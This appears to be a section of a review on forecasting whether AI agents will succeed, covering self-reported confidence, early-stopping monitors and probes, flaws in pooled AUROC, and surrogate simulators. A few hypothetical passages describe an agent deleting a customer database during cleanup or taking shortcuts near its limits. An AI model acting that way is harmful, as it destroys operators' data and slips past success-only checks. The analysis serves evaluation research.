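Ability can be described by a profile instead of a single number. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe each question by its demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Written rubrics define levels from 0 to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 can answer a question at level 4. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

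A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, for instance, has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2 or less on those scales, and the model gets 90.5% right. Questions in OlymMATH Hard have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model gets 13.3% right. The science benchmark GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH, but the model scores slightly lower on GPQA because its questions also require specialist knowledge, which a single difficulty number would not show.

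Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using the demand levels as inputs. The average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question did about as well on familiar tasks, but its performance fell more on new benchmarks. The demand-based predictors' probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, with an average gap of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

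The 0.84 is more impressive in one respect than the nearly identical 0.841 of Ge and colleagues. Each predictor covers a single model, so it can't raise its score by telling strong models from weak ones, and always predicting the model's average would score 0.5. A predictor can still raise its score by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

Unlike Rasch difficulties, a question's demand levels don't depend on which agents are in the table. But profiles carry over to new questions much better than to new models, because the predictor learns from a model's own answers, so a new model has to answer a large set of questions first. In an earlier version of the work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) obtained consistent profiles from a small sample of the questions, which would reduce the number a new model has to answer.

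The larger problem for the shop is that these are language models answering questions, not agents working through hundreds of steps. None of the scales measures whether an agent recovers from its own mistakes. The set also has very few questions at level 5 or above, so it shows little about where the strongest current models begin to fail.

### Asking the agent

The simplest way to forecast an agent's success might be to ask the agent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they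 would fail, but newer and larger models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

Overconfidence can lead a model to accept work that loses money. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices were mostly sensible given their stated probabilities of success, but those probabilities were too high. At a stated probability of 70%, accepting a contract appears to gain 40 cents on average, but if the real chance is 40%, it loses 20 cents on average.

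The models could see how their earlier contracts had gone. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The models that improved did so mainly by declining more contracts, and became only slightly better at choosing which ones to decline.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested forecasts of long agent runs on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines in about four files. Before each run, a second agent built on the same model read the issue and explored the repository, then estimated the chance that the run would succeed. The second agent could not edit files or execute code.

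| Model | Average forecast | Actual success | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score if always forecasting the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Using the overall success rate as the forecast for every task would have given a better Brier score than any of the three models achieved. Consulting several models would not have helped much, because all three agreed on whether a run would succeed for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were right.

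The overconfidence is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the AUROC values are uncertain. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Forecasts made after the run, when the agent could see the finished patch, had slightly lower AUROCs for all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the run because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed. Agents can also report their confidence at every step, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026).

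An operator with enough past results can correct the overconfidence. If runs with a stated chance of 70% succeed 35% of the time, the operator can read 70% as 35%. This improves calibration but not the AUROC, so the weak ranking is the more serious fault. On the same benchmark, Ge and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.763 from task features. But that score pools many agents, and their forecaster without task information reached 0.656. Their predictor had also learned from thousands of recorded outcomes, while the agents in this experiment had no record of their own successes and failures.

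### Uses of a forecast before the first step

Suppose the shop has three open bugs, and the agent's forecast chances of fixing them are 95%, 50% and 5%. If attempts are independent and the shop can test whether a fix is correct, a second attempt at a bug with forecast chance p raises the chance of success by p(1 − p). That is 25 percentage points for the 50% bug and about 5 for each of the others. The shop should use its extra attempts on the 50% bug and perhaps give the hardest one to a person or a stronger model. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, dividing the budget by task difficulty worked better than only stopping runs that looked likely to fail.

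The same forecast can't show which of ten attempts at the middle bug will fail, because it gives each one a 50% chance of success. Forecasts near 0% or 100% do help predict single runs, but on those tasks nearly every run ends the same way.

A predicted chance of success does not show what a failure will look like. The result tables record only whether the agent passed, so a patch that misses one time zone and a run that deletes the customer database both count as a 0. A task's difficulty may help predict misbehavior, since Krsteski and Meyer suggest that agents near the limit of their abilities may be more likely to take shortcuts, but they did not test this. Even when fixing an easy bug, an agent could pass every hidden test but delete the database while cleaning up, and the table would record a success.

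## Predicting the outcome from the first part of a run

Before the first step, every attempt at the delivery-date bug gets the same forecast. By step 20 the attempts have diverged. One agent may have a script that reproduces the error, while another has edited the wrong file. A forecaster who can see those steps should be able to tell good attempts from bad ones, and several research groups have built programs that stop a run once its result looks settled. The groups report high accuracy, but most of it seems to come from recognizing hard tasks, which has proved much easier than detecting that a particular run is going wrong.

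### Decision trees on the agent's visible steps

Shi and colleagues built EarlyEval to make benchmarks cheaper to run. It represents each prefix with about 500 numbers. Some describe what the agent has done, such as how many files it has opened, how long ago it last edited code, and whether it keeps repeating an action. Others summarize the text of the task, the agent's commands and their results. If the benchmark supplies a correct solution, more numbers measure how much the agent's edits overlap with it.

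For training, they cut each recorded run after every step and labeled each prefix with the run's final result. A 100-step run yields 101 prefixes, counting the empty one, and each gets a weight of 1/101 so that long runs don't dominate. They then trained two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure. If either output, after calibration, reaches a chosen threshold, the program stops the run and records the predicted result. Otherwise, the agent continues.

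EarlyEval's trees were tested on agents absent from the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 0.95, EarlyEval stopped 35% of runs and correctly predicted the outcomes of 95% of those. This eliminated 26% of all steps and 33% of input tokens. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 eliminated 63% of steps but raised the average error in an agent's score from 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points.

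Failures were easier to recognize than successes. On Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark without published solutions, the success predictor never reached a threshold of 0.90. The failure predictor stopped 28% of runs at that threshold, and 97% of those predictions were correct. A new harness hurt prediction more than a new model did, presumably because the harness determines the pattern of reading, editing and testing that the trees have learned.

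The agents in these tests were new, but the training data included other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so the trees could learn which tasks agents usually fail.

### Comparing a run with earlier attempts at the same task

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing only runs of the same task by the same model. Its program, Precog-RM, uses a standard text encoder to convert each action and each result into a list of numbers. A small transformer then condenses the whole sequence into one point in a 128-dimensional space. In each round of training, the program receives a few successful and failed runs of one task and classifies other runs of that task. It learns to place runs with the same outcome close together.

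For a new task, the program needs some finished runs with known results. It averages the points of the successes and the points of the failures, and measures how far the current run is from each average. If these distances are d_s and d_f, the predicted chance of success is

p = e^(−d_s) / (e^(−d_s) + e^(−d_f)).

A run at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures has a predicted 73% chance of success. The prediction reaches 90% when the run is 2.2 closer to the successes than to the failures.

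Given complete runs, Precog-RM reached within-task AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.95 on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and between 0.78 and 0.87 on AgentClinic, where agents diagnose simulated patients. A version trained on prefixes stops a run when the predicted chance of success or failure exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of runs on Tau2-Bench with an accuracy of 0.84, and 37% on BFCLv3, a benchmark of function calls, with an accuracy of 0.90. This saved 20% of all steps on Tau2-Bench and 16% on BFCLv3. If the stopped runs were of average length, it stopped them slightly after their midpoint. Its predictions on AgentClinic were near chance.

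These are the best within-task results for any monitor of this kind, but the program needs labeled attempts at the same task. The shop would have to let the agent finish several attempts at the delivery-date bug, including at least one success. Once the agent had succeeded, the shop would no longer need a forecast. The method fits reinforcement learning better, because developers have the model attempt each task many times during training. In one such experiment, Gill and colleagues reduced the computation for training by 47%. The resulting model solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after full training and 20.8% before training. A more cautious setting reduced computation by 10% with no visible loss in performance.

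### Probes on the model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally for each token, and a probe is a simple formula fitted to predict something from them. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate probe for each of the first six rounds of a run, where a round is one action and the environment's response. Each probe uses the activations of one layer at the last token of the agent's action and outputs a failure score.

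Ruan and colleagues' stopping rule lets an operator choose what share of the runs that would succeed must survive all six checks, such as 90%. Setting each check's limit separately doesn't guarantee this share, because the checks may stop different runs. Two checks that each pass 98% of successes would then pass only 96% together. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried 46,656 combinations of limits on one set of tasks and kept the one that saved the most computation while meeting the overall target. Certifying a strict target requires many successful runs. To certify 99% survival with 95% confidence, an operator needs at least 299 of them, even if the checks stop none, because 0.99^299 is about 0.05.

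They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on the text-based crafting game TextCraft and the simulated shop WebShop. In TextCraft, the probes for two of the models had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after a single round. At the 90% target, the method saved between 25% and 60% of generated tokens, depending on the model and the environment. A monitor that used only a few simple features of behavior saved less. In the case with the largest gap, which had a 95% target, the monitor saved 10% and the probes saved 42%.

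### Asking the agent while it works

A monitor can also check the confidence the agent states at each step and stop the run when that confidence falls too low. This needs no training. *Last Step Matters* tested this on five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, that researched difficult questions by searching the web. Each model attempted each question eight times.

Halfway through a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of about 0.60, and none of the other signals, which came from token probabilities, did better. At 90% of the run, every signal was still below 0.70. Stated confidence reached its AUROC of 0.85 only after the last step. A rule that stopped every run with a stated confidence under 80% at the halfway point would have been right 68% of the time. Stopping all runs would have been right 62% of the time, because that is the share that failed.

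The wording of the question may partly explain the weak signal. In the main experiment, the agent rated how likely its next search was to find something useful, not how likely its final answer was to be right. But when the researchers asked one of the models about its final answer, the signal was still weak until the end of the run.

### How a monitor can score 0.90 without watching

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues make the most serious objection to this research, and they illustrate it with two bugs from Django. The same agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A monitor could ignore the runs and give every attempt at the easy bug a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the hard bug a 90% risk. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success.

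| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit toward AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bug | Easy bug | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81, all in the right order |
| Hard bug | Hard bug | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5, all ties |
| Easy bug | Easy bug | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5, all ties |
| Easy bug | Hard bug | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0, in the wrong order |

The total is 90 out of 100, for an AUROC of 0.900. Within either bug, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.500.

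In general, if w is the share of pairs in which the same agent attempts the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for all other pairs).

With two bugs, w is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as tasks are added, because each run is then paired with many more runs of other tasks. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, over 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks or different models. In one collection, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, w is 0.00068. If a monitor went from chance to perfect at telling successful runs of a task from failed runs of the same task, its pooled AUROC on that collection would rise by only 0.00034.

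A predictor can therefore reach a high pooled AUROC without any ability to judge individual runs. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a predictor that used only each model's average failure rate on each task reached 0.945. The reported AUROCs of published monitors range from 0.85 to 0.94. Ge and colleagues reached 0.841 with forecasts made before the first step.

### Testing the monitors within tasks

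Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested several monitors on repeated attempts at the same task. Automata, one of the monitors in the table, reduces a run to a sequence of activity types. Its developers had reported a pooled AUROC of 0.941 on one benchmark.

| Monitor | Point in the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyEval | Before the first action | Up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
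| EarlyEval | End of the run | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |
| Automata | After 1 turn | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' own, on Llama 3 agents | After 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' own, on Llama 3 agents | After 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Early monitors mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks. On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the researchers' own monitor stayed at chance within tasks through turn 20, although its pooled score was about 0.66.

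They also found that some published results use information that isn't available during a run. Researchers often test a monitor at "25% of the run", which requires knowing the run's final length. Failed and successful runs tend to differ in length, so the position of the checkpoint carries information about the outcome. Automata's pooled AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark but only 0.57 at a fixed turn with about as much of the run available. *Last Step Matters* also uses percentages of the final length, but its finding is more persuasive for it because the early signals were weak even with that possible help.

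EarlyEval's trees were tested on tasks that were new to them, whereas for the intended use Shi and colleagues trained them on other agents' attempts at the same tasks. The trees might have learned from those attempts what a failing run of a particular task looks like, so the within-task score on EarlyEval's own benchmarks could be higher, but nobody has reported it.

### What the probes may have detected

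The same doubt applies to the probes of Ruan and colleagues. They made sure that no task appeared in both the training and the test data, but a probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common and recognize a new one. Their AUROC of 0.86 after one round of a crafting game may mostly reflect how long the recipe is. They had up to eight attempts per task, enough to compare attempts at the same task, but their main results all pool attempts across tasks.

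When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fitted probes to two coding models, the average within-task AUROC over the first ten turns was near chance, at 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The activations did contain plenty of information about the task, since probes could identify the code repository almost perfectly. The test was sensitive enough to make a true within-task value above about 0.55 unlikely for one of the models. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a similar pattern in language models that solve reasoning problems without tools. Predictions looked strong when pooled across problems but fell to near chance within a problem.

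The savings that Ruan and colleagues report are still real. If a model never completes a certain recipe, stopping every attempt at it saves tokens, whatever the reason for stopping. But an operator who has results from earlier attempts could get much of that saving by not starting new ones. Some evidence also suggests that their probes detected more than difficulty. For one model in WebShop, the AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. The task description was the same both times, so the increase must come from what happened in between or from the loss of runs that had already finished. Even so, the first search results may be nearly the same in every attempt, in which case they reflect the task and not the run.

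*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports that probes can predict the outcome of a coding agent's edits up to 25 steps ahead. The near-chance results for the final outcome come from the same collection of runs. Both findings can be true, because an agent may represent the code it is about to write without representing whether that code will pass tests it has never seen.

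Precog-RM is harder to reconcile with the negative results, since it compares runs of the same task and still predicts outcomes well. Part of the reason is that its highest scores are for complete runs, not early portions. It also uses examples from the same task, which roughly show what a correct result looks like. In customer service, where success depends on making the right changes to an account, one successful run shows what to change. An example may help less with a coding bug, which can have many correct fixes that look quite different.

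### Why the first half of a run reveals so little

*Last Step Matters* attributes the weak early signals to path switching, or abandoning one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting 70% confidence. It then tried headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize, and then combined the two ideas. By that point its confidence had fallen to 55%. The next page it opened was about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer. A monitor that stopped runs when their confidence was low would have stopped this one a step before it succeeded.

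On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. These figures count only switches where the agent used a phrase such as "let me try a different approach". Checked against human annotations, this method misses about a quarter of switches, so the true numbers are probably higher.

The agent's confidence had almost no correlation with the result before the last switch in a run, but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Difficulty alone did not explain the increase, because the AUROC also rose among questions of similar difficulty. Among hard questions, it rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it, and the increases were similar among medium and easy questions.

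The explanation is plausible, but these numbers don't rule out others. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence for reasons unrelated to switching. An operator also couldn't use the pattern directly, because it's only possible to tell which switch was the last after the run is over.

The shop's equivalent would be an agent that spends 40 steps on the calendar code before noticing that the server's time zone is wrong. At step 20 that run looks bad, but its true chance of success may still be 60%.

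### How accurate a monitor has to be

Stopping a run early can save tokens, but it wastes those already spent if the run would have succeeded. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' replays, allocating a fixed token budget according to task difficulty solved more tasks than stopping runs early. The allocation policy chose which of 250 tasks to attempt next, using another model's results on the same tasks to estimate difficulty. Adding their monitor to this policy reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2 on average, which is within the noise. Using the monitor without the difficulty estimates solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the policy did.

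They then simulated better monitors. Stopping runs at turn 5 became worthwhile once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor's mistakes were concentrated on harder tasks, the required AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00.

The requirement is so high because a weak monitor also stops many runs that would have succeeded. Suppose that a monitor's scores for failing and successful runs follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the operator sets a threshold that stops half of the failing runs. With an AUROC of 0.55, the monitor also stops 43% of the runs that would have succeeded. That share falls to 8% with an AUROC of 0.84 and to about 2% with 0.93.

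The break-even point varies. In the Qwen3-Coder collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a small budget is best used on easy tasks, which rarely fail. An operator with no estimate of task difficulty might benefit from even a weaker monitor. The results also come from replays of recorded runs rather than from stopping agents as they worked.

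A related calculation shows how the decision changes during a run. Suppose a fresh attempt at the delivery-date bug succeeds with probability p and takes 100 steps. The current attempt has completed a fraction f of its steps and now has a chance q of success. The shop wants as many fixes per step as possible, so it should stop and start again only if

q < p(1 − f).

With p = 0.6, restarting is worthwhile at step 10 if the chance of success has fallen below 54%, at step 50 if it is below 30%, and at step 90 only if it is below 6%. A small drop is enough to justify restarting at step 10, but none of the tested monitors can detect one that early. A monitor may be quite accurate by step 90, but by then finishing the run is nearly always worthwhile.

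### What to do after an alarm

The value of an alarm also depends on what the operator does next. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, had a second model interrupt an agent when it predicted failure. One task was to give a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without interruptions, the agent immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". After three interruptions, it doubted itself and returned Chinese characters instead. In that set of runs, the interruptions turned 11 successes into failures and 7 failures into successes.

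Restarting an agent after it finishes seems to work better than interrupting it partway through. *Last Step Matters* compared two approaches. In the first, the agent paused to rethink whenever its confidence dropped. In the second, it finished and, if its final confidence was low, started over with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. The second approach was more accurate with both models on all three benchmarks, for a similar number of steps.

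*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small monitor that stops coding runs partway through. Unlike most others, it was trained partly on pairs of a success and a failure on the same task and on the progress of the tests during a run, and it raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping and restarting from scratch barely changed the share of bugs fixed, from 66.6% to 66.8%. Restarting with the help of the stopped attempt, which may contain useful edits, raised it to 71.8%, so nearly all of the benefit came from how the agent restarted. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) accordingly proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, with the same number of attempts allowed for each alternative.

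### When failure shows early

Weaker agents fail in more recognizable ways. Across 17 models doing general assistant tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that within-task AUROC was lower for more capable models, falling from 0.83 for the weakest to below 0.50 for the two strongest. Within the Llama 3 family, AUROC after ten turns also fell, from 0.64 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.57 for the 405-billion-parameter model. This may help explain the strong results for probes on very small models. *Last Step Matters* found no such trend when predicting from stated confidence, and its most successful model had the highest AUROC at the halfway point. But it tested only five models and pooled the questions.

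If the first trend holds, monitors built on this year's agents will be less useful for next year's. A strong agent corrects its obvious mistakes, so its remaining failures may look like successes until the hidden tests run.

Loops are another early sign of failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years, and it did so again at step 9. Soon afterwards it cycled through the same three buttons for 14 steps, and it eventually reached its 30-step limit. The paper's monitor produced a risk estimate that crossed its threshold at step 8, and the part that tracks repeated actions peaked at step 9.

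Pan and colleagues also changed the training labels. Most monitors are trained with every prefix of a failed run labeled as failing, although the first steps may have been good. Pan and colleagues had a language model find the decisive error, meaning the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labeled only the prefixes from that point on as failing. The share of successful runs that the monitor would wrongly stop fell from around 90% to 28% at a threshold of 0.5. Some of this drop occurs simply because training with fewer failing labels lowers all the risk estimates. A fairer measure sets the threshold so that the monitor stops at most a given share of successful runs. With a limit of 20%, the monitor caught about 44% of failures after the decisive error, and with a limit of 5%, it caught only a little over 20%.

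Early signals are also stronger when actions have lasting effects. An agent at a command line creates and alters files, so its early mistakes can restrict what it can do later, whereas a web search changes nothing and the agent can simply drop a bad idea. On TerminalBench, stated confidence halfway through a run predicted the outcome with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models, and agents switched paths about a quarter as often as on BrowseComp. These scores pool 89 tasks, so part of the signal may again come from differences in task difficulty.

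The extreme case is an error that nobody can undo. Once the shop's agent has deleted the only copy of the customer database, the result of the run is certain, and any monitor that detects the deletion can predict it. But the shop needed the alarm one step earlier. A monitor trained to predict whether a run will pass its tests won't necessarily raise it then, because an agent on its way to a correct fix can also issue a destructive command.

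### The bias in benchmark scores

Stopping runs early and recording predicted results introduces errors into the score, and their size depends on the share of runs stopped and the error rate among them. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 20.4% of runs as successes, and 6.1% of those predictions were wrong, which adds 1.2 percentage points to the average score. It stopped another 14.4% as failures, and 3.3% of those predictions were wrong, which removes 0.5 points. The net increase is close to the average bias of +0.8 points that Shi and colleagues observed.

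On TerminalBench and Toolathlon, they ranked agents with the failure predictor alone. Its mistakes can only lower scores, because they turn successes into failures. Scores fell by an average of up to 2.0 points on TerminalBench, depending on the setting, and by 0.9 points on Toolathlon.

The ranking of the agents changed little, and its correlation with the ranking from the full results was at least 0.96 on every benchmark. But the best agents tended to lose more points than the others. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three all scored slightly too low, while the average agent scored too high. On TerminalBench, one agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points. This is likely because the trees learned from mostly weaker agents, and a stronger agent may be able to recover from situations in which those agents usually failed.

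A developer testing a new model before release is in this position, since the model may be stronger than every agent in the archive. If the benchmark measures a dangerous capability, underestimating the score is more harmful than overestimating it. The evaluator can check for underestimates by finishing a random sample of the stopped runs and counting how often the prediction was wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development, and full runs for any score that a developer intends to publish.

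An evaluator who stops a run early also misses whatever the agent would have done afterwards. For example, the shop's agent might make a correct fix and then delete the customer database while cleaning up, and the evaluator wouldn't see the deletion.

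## Replacing the agent or its environment with a cheaper model

An evaluator can complete a run with a cheaper surrogate for the agent, its environment or both, instead of stopping the run early. A test of a single agent is also a kind of surrogate if the plan is to deploy a team of agents.

### A statistical model in place of a language model

In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied 17 language-model agents placed on a circle. At each step, every agent reads a description of where the others are, measured from its own place, and then moves forward, moves backward or stays put. The researchers wanted to know whether the agents would gather in one place without being asked to. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the language model.

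To replace those calls, they queried GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly on fixed arrangements of agents and fitted a surrogate model that predicts the probability of each action from numerical features of the arrangement. They built a separate surrogate for each of three ways of describing the positions. Before a surrogate replaced the language model in new runs, it had to pass several tests. It had to predict responses to arrangements left out of its training data, and that data had to cover the arrangements that arise when agents interact, since each move changes what the others read next.

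All three surrogates predicted the left-out arrangements well, but the two for agents that read histograms failed on coverage. For one of them, only 5.3% of 1,430 arrangements like those in real runs had adequate support in the training data.

The third surrogate was built for agents that read six summary numbers. When the other agents form two exactly equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, GPT mostly stays where it is, but a 2% imbalance is enough to make it move. The surrogate gave staying an average probability of 13% in arrangements where GPT always moved, probably because it averaged over similar cases. The researchers added a separate predictor for nearly balanced arrangements and tested the revised surrogate on 44 new runs. The average error in the predicted share of agents that move fell by 5.7 percentage points. The error in the final degree of alignment, measured from 0 to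 1, fell by only 0.013, and some predictions did not improve.

The surrogate takes little compute to run, but building it takes many model calls. The researchers made about 166,000 calls to measure GPT's responses to fixed arrangements, equivalent to 98 full runs, though some of these calls served other experiments. A surrogate may also work for only one prompt wording. GPT populations aligned in all 12 runs when the prompt gave the summary numbers and in none of the 24 when it gave histograms, and adding irrelevant text to the same six numbers changed GPT's responses. These agents have three possible actions and no memory. The shop's agent can issue any command and remembers its earlier steps, so a statistical model of it would need far more data.

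### Learning imagined episodes from training logs

Training an agent by reinforcement learning produces a log of thousands of practice episodes. Testers can use this log to look for starting conditions in which the trained agent still fails. For an agent that parks a car, the starting conditions are 24 numbers that give the car's position and heading, the target space and the occupied spaces.

Earlier surrogates predicted failure from these numbers alone. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) describes one, INDAGO, which trains a small neural network on the starting conditions and outcomes in the log, then searches for conditions with a high predicted chance of failure. The paper's own version also favors conditions unlike those it has already found. Both systems then run the agent under the proposed conditions to check whether it fails.

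These surrogates ignore everything that happens between the start and the outcome. DreamTest, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *DREAMTEST*, learns from every step in the log and replaces both the agent and its environment:

1. Convert the starting conditions into an internal state.
2. Predict the agent's next action and use it to update the state, with some randomness.
3. Estimate the chance that the episode ends at this step, and how likely such an ending is to be a failure.
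4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

DreamTest scores an imagined episode by multiplying the chance that it ends at each step by the failure estimate at that step, then adding up the results. For example, if an episode has a 10%, 50% and 40% chance of ending at its first three steps, and the failure estimates there are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, its score is 0.02 + 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.51. DreamTest then averages the scores of several imagined episodes with the same starting conditions.

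| Agent | Failure rate | AUROC, best earlier surrogate | AUROC, DreamTest | New failures in 50 tests, best earlier surrogate | New failures in 50 tests, DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking car | 1.4% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid robot | 6.6% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Self-driving car | 12.8% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

The failure counts are averages for groups of ten surrogates combined with the best search method. The difference for the humanoid robot is not statistically significant. Random testing of the parking agent found 0.5 new failures in 50 tests. The AUROCs are calculated across different starting conditions, so they measure how well a surrogate recognizes difficult situations. A tester looking for failures needs this ability, although it was of little use for deciding which run to stop.

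The imagined episodes were not very accurate. After 30 steps, the average error for the self-driving car was 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 for a forecast that always used the average trajectory in the log. Some imagined cars also kept driving past the point where the real agent crashed. Even so, halving the length of the imagined episodes made the ranking of failures worse for all three agents.

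The log also comes from an agent that was still learning. When Xu and colleagues ran the trained parking agent under the logged conditions, it succeeded in more than half of the cases recorded as failures.

### Robots in learned video simulators

Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly on robots, using video models as the environment. The robot's control program (its policy) chooses a movement, the video model generates the next camera images, and the policy responds to those.

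In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies this way for 30 seconds at a time, starting from the first camera images of real trials. A language model scored each video from 0 to 5. The average scores correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real trials, and the correlation rose with the number of simulated attempts. All 4,186 attempts took about 100 hours on a single graphics processor.

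Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of 1. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight policies' results in a video model with their results in more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were too low.

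Other simulators are too optimistic about weak policies. On 12 combinations of policy and task, *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 for its simulator, and 0.33 and 0.67 for two others. Its predictions roughly follow the line

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points,

so a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would get a prediction of 19%. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a likely cause: video models sometimes show a completed task after the robot has failed to grasp the object. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) accordingly lists the ranking of policies, their success and their risks as separate things that a simulator should preserve, although its own main measure is a correlation.

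Some high correlations come from a task that is easier than forecasting. The simulator in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but it was given the full sequence of each policy's actions. This tests whether the simulator can predict the consequences of known actions. Forecasting also requires predicting which actions the policy would take in response to the simulator's own images.

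### How errors add up over a run

Suppose that a simulated shop returns the right result for 99% of the agent's commands, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it makes no errors in a run of 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

For a 95% chance of an error-free run, the simulator could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

In practice, errors aren't independent, because one error can cause others. Jeon and colleagues explain that a video model normally learns to continue real images, but in a long simulation it has to continue images it generated itself. Any flaw in those images makes them less like its training data, so the model is more likely to make another error. They reduce this problem by training the model partly on its own slightly flawed images.

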